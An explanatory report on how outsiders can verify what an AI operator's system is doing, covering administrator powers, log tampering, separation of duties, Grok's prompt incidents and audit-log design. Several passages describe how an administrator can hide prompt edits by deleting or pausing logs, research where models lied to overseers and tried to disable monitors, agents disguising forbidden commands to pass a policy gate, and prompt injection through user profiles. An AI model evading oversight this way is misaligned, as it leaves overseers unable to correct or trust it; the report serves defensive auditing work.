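# Who can verify what an AI operator's system is doing: administrator access, audit logs and outside checks

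## Why an operator's audit of its own system depends on its administrators

The operator of an AI system, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant or an automated claims handler, is the organisation that controls the computers the system runs on. It may have trained the underlying model itself or may rent one from another company. Operators make claims about their systems, for example that a certain model version answers customers, that a filter checks every reply or that a person approves every payment. Customers, regulators, auditors and the operator's own board must decide whether to believe these claims, and most of the evidence they receive, such as settings pages, log files and internal test reports, comes from the operator.

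A check that rests on records and access under the operator's control is a self-audit, even if an outside firm carries it out. Its weak point is the privileged administrators, the people or programs whose accounts can change a system, its access rules or its records, including the audit trail (the time-ordered record of what the system did and who changed it). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines auditability as the ability of authorised parties to reconstruct and verify what an AI agent (a system that acts through software tools) decided and did. It leaves building and protecting the logs to the agent's developers and deployers, so the party under examination produces most of the evidence.

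### The layers of a deployed system

An AI system is more than its model, and the same model behaves quite differently under different instructions. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) counts the prompts and the databases from which a system retrieves documents as parts of the system, because they strongly influence what it can do. A typical deployment has at least eight layers, and someone holds administrator power over each.

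| Layer | What it is | What its administrator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers, learned in training, that turn input into output | Swap in another version under the same product name |
| Serving software | The program that loads the weights and runs each request | Load a different file, change how random the replies are, alter the version number the program reports |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text | Rewrite them for everyone or for selected users |
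| Input and output filters | Programs that block certain requests and replies | Loosen them, switch them off, exempt an account |
| Routing | Rules that choose which model answers which request | Send an auditor's test account to a different model from the one customers get |
| Tools | Connections for searching files, sending email or running code | Add a tool or widen its permissions |
| Account system | The list of who may log in and do what | Create an account, grant it powers, remove it afterwards |
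| Logs | Records of requests, replies, actions and changes | Stop recording, edit or delete entries, shorten how long the system keeps them |

One person may hold several of these powers at once. Root access, the highest level of control over a computer, includes control over its security settings and local logs, so someone with root access to the machine that runs the serving software can alter both the software and the record of that change in the same session.

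Administrators need most of these powers for ordinary work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes AI company staff who may be able to modify system prompts, adjust behavioural guidelines and change tool connections, and who could misdirect a system deliberately or through a badly written prompt. Even the power to stop recording has a legitimate use. Special Publication 800-53, the catalogue of security controls from the US standards institute NIST, calls for designated staff to be able to change what a system logs, so that they can extend logging during a threat or cut it back to save resources.

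### What was running, what it did, who changed it

An outsider who asks whether an operator's statement is true may be asking any of three things, and they need different records.

Establishing *what was running* means identifying the versions in use at a particular time. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) considers the claim that a deployed agent is the one its operator documented. To check it, an auditor needs identifiers from the run's record for the model, its tool descriptions and each control around it, such as an approval step. A model name alone covers only one row of the table above. All the identifiers must match the versions in force.

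Establishing what a system did requires records of actual runs, because its settings show only what it could do. Zhao describes a hypothetical case in which a firm's agent summarises documents and emails them. Its task involves a single outside lawyer, but its configuration lets it write to any address. That finding about permissions doesn't establish whether the agent emailed anyone else in March.

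Establishing *who changed it* depends on the history of changes and of accounts, and an account's history doesn't by itself show who was using the account. In the same case, the mail gateway shows four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log has three. The agent may have sent the extra email by a route that isn't logged, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account.

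An operator can answer one of these questions well and leave the others unanswered. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because operators keep adjusting models and the software around them.

### One hour with a different prompt

Suppose an operator runs an assistant that helps people choose savings accounts. The approved system prompt includes an instruction to state an account's fees before recommending it. An administrator removes that instruction at 14:00 and puts it back at 15:00. The system logs each change with the time and the administrator's username, but the administrator deletes both entries. A week later, an auditor asks whether the approved prompt was in force all month.

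1. The auditor compares the current prompt with the approved one. They match word for word, and so do their hashes (short fingerprints that in practice change whenever the text changes).
2. The auditor reads the change log for the month and finds no edits.
3. Had nobody touched the prompt, the auditor would have found exactly the same prompt, the same hash and the same log.
4. These findings therefore cannot help the auditor tell an untouched month from one in which this administrator made the edit and hid it.

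Zhao gives a short proof of the general form of step 4. If two possible histories leave identical records, but the operator's claim is true in only one of them, a checking rule that reads only those records must return the same verdict for both. It can avoid error only by returning "undecidable". Signing the log does not change this, because the signatures on the remaining entries are valid even if an action was never logged. The proof assumes that the audited party may omit entries but never invents them. The auditor would be in a worse position if the operator could also invent entries.

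The administrator could also have switched off change logging at 13:59 and back on at 15:01, which is less clumsy than deletion because it leaves no records to delete. In its catalogue, NIST warns that privileged users who are themselves subject to an audit may inhibit the auditing or modify the records.

A record is reliable evidence only about people who could not have altered or prevented it. The change log in the example is good evidence about a developer who can edit prompts but cannot touch logging, because any change that developer made would appear in it. It is no evidence about the administrator, who could have removed the entry or stopped it from being written. The log's value therefore depends on whom the auditor has reason to doubt, which is why Zhao wants the writer of each record identified in a claim before anyone starts checking.

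The administrator may still have missed something. If the operator stores replies, those from that hour would recommend accounts without mentioning fees. A handful of them could be mistaken for ordinary lapses, though, since a language model does not always follow its instructions. A backup might also hold the deleted entries. One authentic copy of the 14:30 prompt, held by someone the administrator could not influence, would refute the claim. To support it, the auditor needs records from outside the administrator's control that would have shown any such edit.

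### Honest error, dishonest insider, dishonest operator

How much a self-audit can verify depends on which of three situations it has to withstand. An auditor usually does not know in advance which one applies, and can test for the worst without accusing anyone.

**Honest error** covers failures that happen without anyone intending to mislead. An engineer pastes in the wrong prompt, an update resets a filter, or the logging program loses data. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 9.66% of records disappeared silently when two processes wrote to the same ledger at once, and 31.32% when eight did. Software reading the ledger also skipped damaged lines without warning unless it counted them separately. Self-audit works well against honest error because nobody is trying to defeat it. The engineer who pasted the wrong prompt has left the log entry in place, and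 a second count of requests, such as one from the network equipment, will reveal that a ledger has lost a tenth of them. Someone has to compare the two counts, though, because an auditor who reads only the ledger will miss the loss.

**A dishonest insider** is someone with authorised access, including a contractor or a cloud provider's employee, who acts against the operator and hides it. *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2023) describes a case at an ordinary technology company. Nickolas Sharp, a senior developer with administrator access to his employer's cloud servers, downloaded gigabytes of confidential data in December 2020. He changed the rules on how long the company kept its logs, and he renamed session files to make colleagues appear responsible. While working on the team repairing the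 damage, he sent the company an anonymous ransom demand for about $1.9 million.

In another case, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Muneeb Akhter deleted about 96 databases of U.S. government information and, roughly a minute after deleting one of them, asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs. According to the indictment, he and his brother Sohaib had just lost their jobs, and they then deleted event logs and reinstalled the operating systems on their company laptops.

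Self-audit can be useful against such people. The operator wants the truth, has other staff who can look for it, and probably holds records that the insider forgot or could not reach. But the audit is limited to what those records show, and Sharp's place on the repair team shows how an insider can end up helping to run the inquiry. The audit's value therefore depends heavily on whether the operator has divided powers among its administrators.

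**A dishonest operator** is an organisation whose management, or whose administrators with management's consent, wants outsiders to believe something false. Standard controls on audit records were designed to protect an organisation from its own staff. NIST recommends letting only some privileged users manage logging, giving others read-only access so that they cannot delete records to hide what they did, and requiring two people to approve deletions. It lets the organisation choose which users and records each control covers. These controls give outsiders little protection from the organisation itself, since two employees following the same instruction satisfy a two-person rule. A dishonest operator can also avoid scrutiny without falsifying anything, by never recording system prompt changes or by keeping logs for only a week, and can give cost as the reason.

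Self-audit is weak here, and outside audit may be only a partial remedy for now. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders should sceptically review what companies report about themselves, but they think the levels of audit that could rule out serious deception by a company are not yet feasible.

### The case for self-audit

Self-audit is still useful, and it is widely used. Accountants who audit US listed companies follow *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard set by the PCAOB, the board that oversees them. Under that standard, evidence from a knowledgeable independent source is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone. Auditors can still use company records, which are more reliable when the company's controls over them work, but they must test either the accuracy and completeness of the records or the controls. Staff answers to an auditor's questions are not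 enough by themselves to show that a control works.

Operators also know their own systems best. An engineer who built the routing rules can spot a wrong one in minutes, while an outsider might need a week to learn that the rules exist. Most failures are probably honest mistakes, too, although any count would rely on operators' own records. But people who know a system well can still miss problems in it, even when they are honest. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. He spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring and security systems that the AI company Anthropic uses for its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

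The best argument for trusting a self-audit to reveal the operator's own misconduct is that lies are hard to keep consistent with other evidence. Customers in the savings example hold copies of what the assistant told them. A cloud provider has its own usage records, and a company that rents out the model may log requests. The administrator who deleted entries on instruction may leave and disclose it. When two sources conflict, AS 1105 requires the auditor to resolve the conflict, so a false log can lead to an investigation.

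The risk of being contradicted by outsiders is probably a decent safeguard for routine claims about a product that many people use, but it weakens as fewer outsiders can see the thing in question. A company's bank can confirm a balance to the auditor, but as Zhao points out, an agent's log has no independent counterpart by default. Customers see replies but never the system prompt, and few keep the replies. Employees' accounts also need checking. After the FBI had searched his home, Sharp posed as a whistleblower and gave the press a false story about his employer's handling of the breach. The share price fell by about 20%, a loss of over $4 billion in market value.

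### Systems that only the operator uses

The fewest people can observe an AI system when it is deployed internally, which Stix and colleagues define as making it available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. AI companies use their models this way to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. Kwon and Casper note that a public product generates user reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors. An internal system generates none of these, and information leaves the company only when the company releases it. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data.

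Systems used inside a company are also harder to track than public ones. Companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and give them powers that customers' chatbots lack, such as starting training runs. Staff can continuously retrain a system and change what it is connected to, without public releases to separate one version from the next. Even an honest operator may therefore struggle to establish what was running on a given afternoon.

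Current rules narrow the gap only a little. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But Charnock and colleagues find that neither SB 53 nor the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies what developers should disclose about internal deployments. Kwon and Casper find no mechanism in SB 53 for independently verifying the summaries. Internal systems may receive careful scrutiny, but Stix and colleagues note that there is no public evidence either way.

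Internal AI systems can also have administrator access. Charnock and colleagues define the internal models they discuss by a set of tasks that includes maintaining core development and deployment infrastructure. An agent doing that work may need an account that can change the software around it and possibly the logs of its own actions. If it can change those logs, they are no better as evidence against the agent than the savings assistant's change log was against its administrator.

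## Finding out who has administrator power and dividing it

In February 2025, users of the social network X noticed a new instruction in the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs there. The instruction was to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder who led xAI's engineering, said in public posts that an employee had added it without asking anyone to confirm it, and that xAI removed it once users pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He wrote that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that Musk had played no part.

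Outsiders could check some of that account. xAI let users see Grok's prompt at the time, so anyone could read the instruction, and Euronews (2025) reported that its fact-checkers had corroborated the removal. Nobody outside the company could check who had typed the instruction, whether a manager had asked for it or what Musk knew, because that would have required xAI's own records and accounts from the people involved.

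The removal also did not show that xAI had stopped steering Grok on the subject. In early March, Grok answered "Elon Musk" without hedging when Euronews asked it about disinformation. By April it had stopped criticising Musk and Trump in this way, according to tests in The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), although xAI maintained that the prompt was the same. The Decoder suspects that xAI retrained the model or adjusted its output by other means. It inferred this only from changed answers, and a chatbot's answers vary from run to run, but someone who can see only the prompt cannot rule it out.

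The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. Grok began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduces, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said someone had circumvented its existing code review for prompt changes but, as Cheddar noted, did not say who.

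Reporters from three news organisations independently documented Grok's replies, which X then appears to have deleted. Evidence about the instruction itself was weaker, because a screenshot of the temporary prompt came from Grok, and a language model's description of its own instructions may be wrong.

xAI promised three things. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, add checks to stop individual employees from making unauthorised changes, and staff a monitoring team round the clock.

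If xAI's explanations are true, the two incidents had different causes. In February, one employee could deploy a change without anyone else's approval. In May, the company had a review rule, but at least one person had enough access to bypass it.

### Whether xAI kept its promises

xAI did publish the prompts, which was more than most of its competitors offered. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison of AI companies from that July, lists no disclosure of system prompts by OpenAI or Google DeepMind for their most advanced systems.

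The published prompt history soon proved incomplete. On 7 July 2025, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time, an update to the code around Grok restored old instructions, and the chatbot posted antisemitic messages. The update stayed live for 16 hours, according to xAI's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. This time xAI did not blame a rogue employee, so by its account the update was an honest error. But the software developer Simon Willison found that the published prompts did not contain some of the wording xAI blamed for the episode. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison attributes the omission to staff copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and recommends that the deployment software publish each new prompt automatically.

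xAI went on publishing for some months. Willison (2025) links to a prompt change that the company posted in mid-July, for example. In September 2026, however, the GitHub page of xAI showed that the prompt collection had last changed on 18 November 2025, while the company had updated other collections that same month. The product list on xAI's *Grok Voice 3.0* page dates the launch of a new model, Grok 4.6, to 12 August 2026. Perhaps the prompts stayed the same for nine months, or xAI now publishes them somewhere else. More likely it let the promise lapse. In spring 2026 Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI company that published the prompts of its chat products.

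The promises about review and monitoring are much harder to assess, because neither control leaves a public trace when it works. In August 2026, X users wrote false accusations and threats against Musk into their own profiles, then asked Grok to repeat the profile text, and it did. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* reports that the posts quickly disappeared and that xAI issued no formal statement. A monitoring team or X's ordinary moderators may have removed them. The users who caused this incident had no administrator power, but an outsider who saw one of Grok's replies could easily have blamed another change to the prompt.

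### Making the inventory

An operator can look for accounts like the one behind the May incident before anyone misuses them. It does so by making an inventory of administrator power. For each layer of the system, from the model weights to the logs, the inventory lists every person and program able to do any of six things:

- read it
- change it
- deploy a change, meaning put it into live use
- grant someone else access
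- stop the logging of changes
- delete the records.

The list should include read access because people who can read the live prompt can leak it, and their copies can later serve as evidence.

The work goes in this order:

1. Export the accounts and permissions from every system that can affect a layer. As well as the servers, this means the cloud provider's control panel, the code store, the password vault, the backups and the software that manages staff laptops. An organisation chart is a poor substitute, because people often keep old permissions when they change jobs.
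2. Put names to each account. A shared or emergency account needs the name of everyone who can get its password. An automated account, which a program uses, needs the names of those who can edit the program or copy its key.
3. Trace indirect powers. Someone who can reset a colleague's password can act as that colleague, and someone who can restore an old backup can bring back an old prompt.
4. Add outsiders: contractors, the cloud provider's staff and, if the operator rents its model, the staff of the company that supplies it.
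5. Test the result. Ask someone with no listed power to attempt a harmless edit, and check that the system refuses and logs the attempt. Then compare the inventory with six months of change records. Any account that made a change but is missing from the inventory points to a mistake in the earlier steps.

The account administrator who runs the export in step 1 could omit an account. An auditor can reduce that risk by watching the export run and comparing the result with an independent list, such as the cloud provider's record of active accounts. The procedure is good at finding forgotten permissions, and it can expose an insider's hidden account if someone else carries it out. It offers much less protection against a dishonest operator, which can hide a whole server from the auditor.

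### A worked example

Suppose five employees run the savings assistant whose prompt an administrator altered for an hour. A prompt writer drafts the system prompt, filters and tool settings, and a release manager approves changes to them. A platform engineer has root access to the servers. An account administrator controls who may log in, and a log administrator keeps the records.

Two programs also have powers. A deployment program copies approved changes to the live servers. An AI coding agent repairs failed deployments, and someone has given it a copy of the deployment program's key for convenience. The cloud provider's support staff can reach the storage that holds the logs.

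| Layer | Read | Change | Deploy | Grant access | Stop logging | Delete records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, filters, tools | Prompt writer, release manager, platform engineer, coding agent | Prompt writer, platform engineer, coding agent | Deployment program after the release manager's approval; platform engineer; coding agent | Account administrator | Platform engineer | Log administrator, cloud staff |
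| Weights, serving software, routing | Platform engineer | Platform engineer | Platform engineer | Account administrator | Platform engineer | Log administrator, cloud staff |
| Account system | Account administrator, log administrator | Account administrator | Changes take effect at once | Account administrator | Account administrator | Log administrator, cloud staff |
| Logs | Log administrator, cloud staff | Log administrator, cloud staff | Changes take effect at once | Account administrator | Log administrator | Log administrator, cloud staff |

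There is also an emergency account, which belongs in every cell. The platform engineer and the account administrator can each open it alone.

According to the operator's procedures, altering the prompt and hiding the change would take three people: the prompt writer to make the edit, the release manager to approve it and the log administrator to delete the entries. A reviewer can find the real number by first listing one person's powers from the table. The reviewer then adds the powers of every account that person can open, create, reset or instruct, and repeats this step with the added powers until the list stops growing. If the final list includes the powers to change the system, deploy the change, and prevent or delete every record of it, that person can make and hide a change alone. If nobody can, the reviewer checks every pair, and then every group of three.

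For this operator, the search gives these results:

- The platform engineer qualifies alone. Root access is enough to stop the logging, alter the prompt on the server and start the logging again.
- The account administrator also qualifies alone. The table shows no power to edit prompts, but this person can take on the roles of the prompt writer, release manager and log administrator, make the change, and delete the entries, including those about the new roles.
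- The prompt writer can get round the release manager by instructing the coding agent to deploy the change with its copied key. Hiding the change would still take the log administrator or someone on the cloud provider's staff.
- The log administrator and the cloud staff can erase records but cannot change what the assistant does.

The smallest group is therefore one person, and either of two employees could be that person. A larger operator needs a program to find the smallest group, since 200 administrators make 19,900 pairs, but the program would be short.

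### Separating duties and requiring a second person

The usual remedy is separation of duties, which means dividing powers so that no one person can make a change, approve it and erase its record. Under control AC-5 in the NIST catalogue, an organisation should write down which duties it needs to keep apart and set account permissions to match. NIST also advises that the people who administer access should not administer the audit functions. The savings operator gives these two jobs to different employees, but one of them can take over the other's role at any time, so the duties are not effectively separated.

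Two-person approval is a stricter measure for selected commands. Under NIST's control AC-3(2), the system carries out such a command only after two authorised people approve it. A written rule that staff must seek approval is weaker, because someone whose account can act without approval can ignore it. xAI's description of the May incident fits that pattern. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder, and tells organisations to consider the risk of delay when safety depends on an immediate response.

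The second person has to approve the exact text that will go live. If the system records only an approval for "the prompt change", the requester can show the approver a harmless draft and then swap in another. Software can prevent this by storing a hash of the approved text and checking that the text being deployed matches it.

Operators can also replace permanent powers with temporary ones. An engineer who needs root access requests it for a named task, and the system withdraws it after, say, an hour. NIST's AC-2(2) calls for systems to disable or remove temporary and emergency accounts automatically after a set period. Temporary access reduces the number of people who could act at any moment. It also attaches a stated reason to each use, which a reviewer can compare with what the engineer did. But whoever grants temporary access still has a permanent power, so the grants need a second approver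 too.

Most operators will also need emergency access, because a two-person rule could lock out the only engineer available to repair the account system if it fails at night. But an account that skips every approval is also the easiest to misuse. A sensible arrangement is to split the password between two people, alert someone outside their team whenever they use it, change it afterwards, and review the session the next working day. The reviewer should check what the engineer did and whether there was really an emergency.

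NIST's AC-6(9) adds that systems should log every use of a privileged function. These logs may deter or expose misuse by anyone who cannot erase the entries.

The savings operator could use these measures to make four repairs. Root access would require the release manager's approval and expire after an hour. The release manager would also have to approve any access the account administrator grants. The platform engineer and the account administrator would each hold half of the emergency password. The coding agent would lose its copy of the deployment key.

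If the search is run again, nobody qualifies alone, but three pairs still do. The release manager qualifies with either the platform engineer or the account administrator, and those two also qualify as a pair because they can open the emergency account together. Since the release manager is in two of the three pairs, the operator might give one of the release manager's approvals to somebody else.

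### AI agents that hold credentials

The coding agent in the example is a privileged administrator, although no manager is likely to think of it as a member of staff. Similarly, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, find that most US government programmes against insider risk define an insider as "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover an AI model that can read classified files. In research settings, models have lied to their overseers, covertly gained access to restricted tools and tried to disable the mechanisms that monitor them. The paper acknowledges that behaviour in adversarial tests doesn't necessarily carry over to real deployments. It still recommends testing models in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously and limiting the harm they can do if both testing and monitoring fail.

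An agent with a powerful key is a risk even if it follows every instruction, because it may follow the wrong person's. Someone making an inventory therefore doesn't need to decide how likely a model is to misbehave. The August 2026 Grok incident was roughly of this kind: strangers got their own words into Grok's posts through text it was processing. If the savings operator's coding agent reads bug reports from customers, a customer might be able to influence a deployment. Each agent therefore needs its own account, so that the log records its actions separately from the deployment program's, and an inventory entry that names everyone whose text can reach it.

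Separation of duties can apply to agents too. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, a September 2026 preprint, the independent researcher Qishuai Jing divided the work among four roles:

1. A planner, which is the agent itself, proposes an action.
2. A policy gate, an ordinary program with a file of 17 rules, allows the action, denies it or refers it to a human.
3. An executor carries out the action only with the gate's approval. Each approval works once, and only for the exact bytes that the gate examined.
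4. An auditor goes through the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved.

Jing tested this arrangement on 313 cases, including 117 workable attacks in which the agent disguised a forbidden command. With no protection, 98.3% of those attacks succeeded. The full set of roles reduced this to 30.8%, and adding an operating-system sandbox, which restricts where the agent's programs can write, reduced it to 7.7%. The hash check before execution made no difference to disguised commands, but it raised the share of attempts to tamper after approval that the system blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

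The 7.7% comes partly from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran the relevant attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of 66 had an effect. That is a similar rate, but they were not the five the simulation had predicted. One of them deleted a file on another drive without triggering any warning.

For comparison, Jing gave three commercial language models a system prompt telling them to seek approval before any dangerous action. Together, the models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. Such an instruction has the same weakness as a review rule that an employee can bypass.

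The protection also had drawbacks. The deployed version refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%) because the gate and the sandbox had different rules about where the agent could write. Preventing the log from losing records when several processes wrote at once made each write about 4.5 times slower. Finding the oldest entry in a 50,000-line log took 676 milliseconds, or 228 after improvements. The system was also difficult to build correctly. Jing found four defects, one of which let an agent reuse an old approval, and found all of them by running the tests after a design review had found none.

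The results come from one author and one Windows computer. More importantly, the study assumes that the agent cannot modify the gate, its rules or the log. It therefore tests a defence against the agent and provides little evidence about the administrator who maintains that defence. Jing also cites a warning from an industry analysis that agents can evade separation of duties by routing requests through one another, which matters to anyone who plans to use a second agent as the approver. Two agents that take instructions from the same person should count as one in the search for the smallest group.

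### What AI companies promise about insiders

The security commitments that AI companies publish deal mainly with theft of model weights. In the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to controls against most insider risk for models that needed its third level of protection. When it put that level into effect the same month, its listed measures included two-person authorisation for access to weights. But the policy excluded insiders working for a state and "sophisticated insiders", a term covering people with lasting access to the systems that process the weights or the ability to request more access. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also treats security chiefly as a matter of keeping weights from leaving the company.

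The exclusion is understandable, since engineers who run those systems every day are very hard to stop. But it means the promise doesn't cover many of the people whom an inventory would put in its smallest groups. A commitment about theft, even if the company keeps it perfectly, also gives little assurance about changes, because an administrator can edit a system prompt and delete the record without stealing anything. xAI's May 2025 promise addressed prompt changes directly, but outsiders have had no way to check the review behind it.

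Companies revise these documents often, so an assessor should find the version in force on the date in question and check which layers it covers, which insiders it excludes, and whether the two-person rule applies to changes and deletions as well as to copying.

### How much a second approver helps

Suppose, for illustration, that an operator has 200 administrators, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of attempting misuse in a given year. The chance that none of them tries is 0.999^200, or about 82%, so the chance of at least one attempt is about 18%.

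If every change needs a second approver, and approvers approve 20% of bad requests, each administrator's yearly chance of succeeding falls from 0.1% to 0.02%. The chance that at least one of 200 administrators succeeds in a year is then 1 − 0.9998²⁰⁰, or about 4%.

The benefit shrinks if people can keep trying. An administrator who submits the same bad request to five different approvers, each with an independent 20% chance of approving it, will succeed about 67% of the time. If all would-be offenders did this, the yearly chance of a success would rise to about 13%. An operator should therefore investigate refused requests. Having fewer administrators also helps a lot. With 20 instead of 200, and one attempt each, the yearly chance of a success drops to about 0.4%.

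All of these calculations assume that administrators and approvers act independently. They do not when an executive orders the change, because the requester and the approver are both following the same instruction. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that an executive gives an improper order, and that staff always comply. The total yearly chance of misuse is then about 8.7%. Adding another approver to every request would reduce the ordinary risk from about 4% to 0.8%, but the total would fall only to about 5.8%, because the extra approver does not reduce the risk from executive orders.

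Grok again provides an example. According to WBUR (2025), a user asked it to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk was displeased and said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok then answered the same question with "low fertility rates". *The New York Times* examined such shifts by asking Grok 41 political questions under system prompts that xAI had used at different times. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, the newspaper found that xAI had pushed Grok's answers to the right, sometimes directly in response to Musk's complaints.

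Nobody has called these changes unauthorised. The head of a company is entitled to change its product, and a two-person rule would probably have recorded two valid approvals. The word "unauthorised" in xAI's 2025 statements means only that a change broke the company's own rules. A customer who wants to know whether Grok is neutral needs to know what changed and why, whether or not anyone approved it.

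Former employees describe xAI as a company in which an approver might have found it hard to refuse. The Chinese-language World Journal's *馬斯克合併xAI與SpaceX 引發離職潮 前員工曝內部2亂象* relays anonymous accounts, first reported by The Verge, that xAI often decided on product launches quickly and without full review, in a company-wide group chat that included Musk. The people who gave these accounts had left the company and may have had grievances. In a lawsuit over sexual images, New Mexico alleges that Musk and xAI deployed Grok without adequate safeguards despite repeated warnings from employees and testers, according to News' *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026). Musk had earlier denied that Grok produced sexual images of children.

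An operator can restore some independence by choosing an approver whom the executive cannot dismiss, such as someone who reports to the board's audit committee. This helps only if the committee would back a refusal, which is doubtful where the executive also controls the board. Even then, a two-person rule that the software enforces makes it harder to carry out the executive's order quietly, because the executive has to involve at least two employees and either may later tell an investigator.

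## Choosing what to record and who holds the records

A list of administrators shows who could have changed a system, but an auditor needs records to find out whether anyone did. Long before any dispute begins, the operator has usually decided what those records contain and who can delete them. If nobody recorded an event when it happened, it is very hard to prove months later.

### A log entry for one request

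The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) advises developers of AI agents to log inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. An auditor also needs to know which settings were in force and who was involved.

The entry below comes from the savings assistant at 14:30 on the day an administrator removed the fee instruction for an hour. A customer has asked the assistant to open an account at a partner bank, an action that requires an employee's approval. The gateway is a program that every request and tool call should pass through.

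| Field | Example | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | 41,620,118; 12 March, 14:30:07 | Gateway |
| Person behind the request | Customer c-2209, who logged in with a password and phone code | Account system |
| Account that acted | savings-assistant-live | Account system |
| Model | Version 4.2; hash of the weights file 9c1e… | Serving software |
| System prompt | Hash c07e… (the approved prompt's hash is 5ad0…) | Gateway, from the text it sent to the model |
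| Filters | Input filter 12 on, output filter 9 on, no exemptions | Filter programs |
| Request and reply | Hashes of both; full text in a separate store | Gateway |
| Tool call | Open "Easy Saver" account, deposit £500 | Gateway |
| Approval | Employee e-14, 14:30:05, for the hash of this exact call | Approval program |
| Result | Account 7731 opened, 14:30:09 | Partner bank's server |

The system prompt row would have exposed the administrator. With only a change log, hiding the edit meant deleting two entries. If the assistant handles ten requests a second and the log entry for each request includes the prompt's hash, the administrator would also have to falsify 36,000 entries from that hour. The gateway must compute the hash from the text it sends, because a version number copied from a settings file might stay the same after an edit.

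Each log entry needs to identify both the account that acted and the person behind it, because an agent uses its own account to act on someone's behalf. Other companies may need to identify the agent too. Bengio and colleagues describe how OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests so that a receiving site can verify where they came from. If the site logs the signed requests, it holds a second record that OpenAI doesn't control.

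The agent's reasoning is worth keeping, but it is the model's own output and may not reflect what caused the action. An investigator should check it against other evidence.

Each administrator action needs its own log entry showing who acted, which temporary grant of access they used, what command they ran, and the hash of the setting before and after. These entries should cover changes to logging and retention as well as to the AI system. Each read of the log also needs an entry with the reader's name, the search and the number of records it returned, because people who read logs can see customers' private messages, and someone planning to hide an action may first check what the log captured.

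### How a log of reads exposed the Exchange Online intrusion

The US State Department found intruders in its email in 2023 because it recorded every read. That May and June, Storm-0558, a hacking group linked to China, got into mailboxes on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. The group had stolen a Microsoft signing key from 2016. Combined with a flaw in Microsoft's checks, the key gave access to "essentially any Exchange Online account", according to the official review quoted in Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024). The intruders reached 22 organisations and more than 500 people, according to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558, urges security reforms*. CIO Dive reports that they took about 60,000 emails from the State Department.

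The department's staff caught the group with a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records when a person or program opens messages. They had written an alert for it, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", according to ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*. They also knew which programs normally read the department's mail, so an unfamiliar one stood out. The department told Microsoft on 16 June, a day after noticing the odd activity. In a joint advisory, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, wrote that they knew of no other log that would have detected the activity.

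The State Department had this log because it paid for a higher tier of service, according to Mammoth Times' *Biden review board blames Microsoft for China hack that targeted US officials*. A customer on a cheaper plan could have had the same intruders in its mailboxes and no record of them to search. The company that ran the service had not noticed the intruders.

Operators that rent a model and customers who buy an AI product both depend on their supplier's logs. Their contracts should list which events the supplier must give them records of, including when its staff read their data. These logs are still weak evidence about the supplier's own conduct, because the supplier writes them.

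### Writing the record before the action

A program can write a record before it lets an action go ahead, or it can release the action and write the record in the background. Background writing is faster, but if the machine crashes in between, the action has happened and its record is gone. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measures what it costs to avoid that. The paper describes a prototype that checks each AI request against a fixed policy in five steps:

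1. It decides whether the policy allows the request, and gives the request the next number in a sequence.
2. It writes a record containing hashes of the request and the policy. The prompt's text stays out of the record.
3. Depending on the setting, it either waits for the computer to confirm that the record is in permanent storage or carries on at once.
4. It signs a receipt that gives the record's number and states whether the prototype waited for that confirmation.
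5. It returns the decision and the receipt, and the action can go ahead.

If a write fails, the prototype stops instead of skipping a number. A full disk would therefore halt the service, which some operators will find hard to accept.

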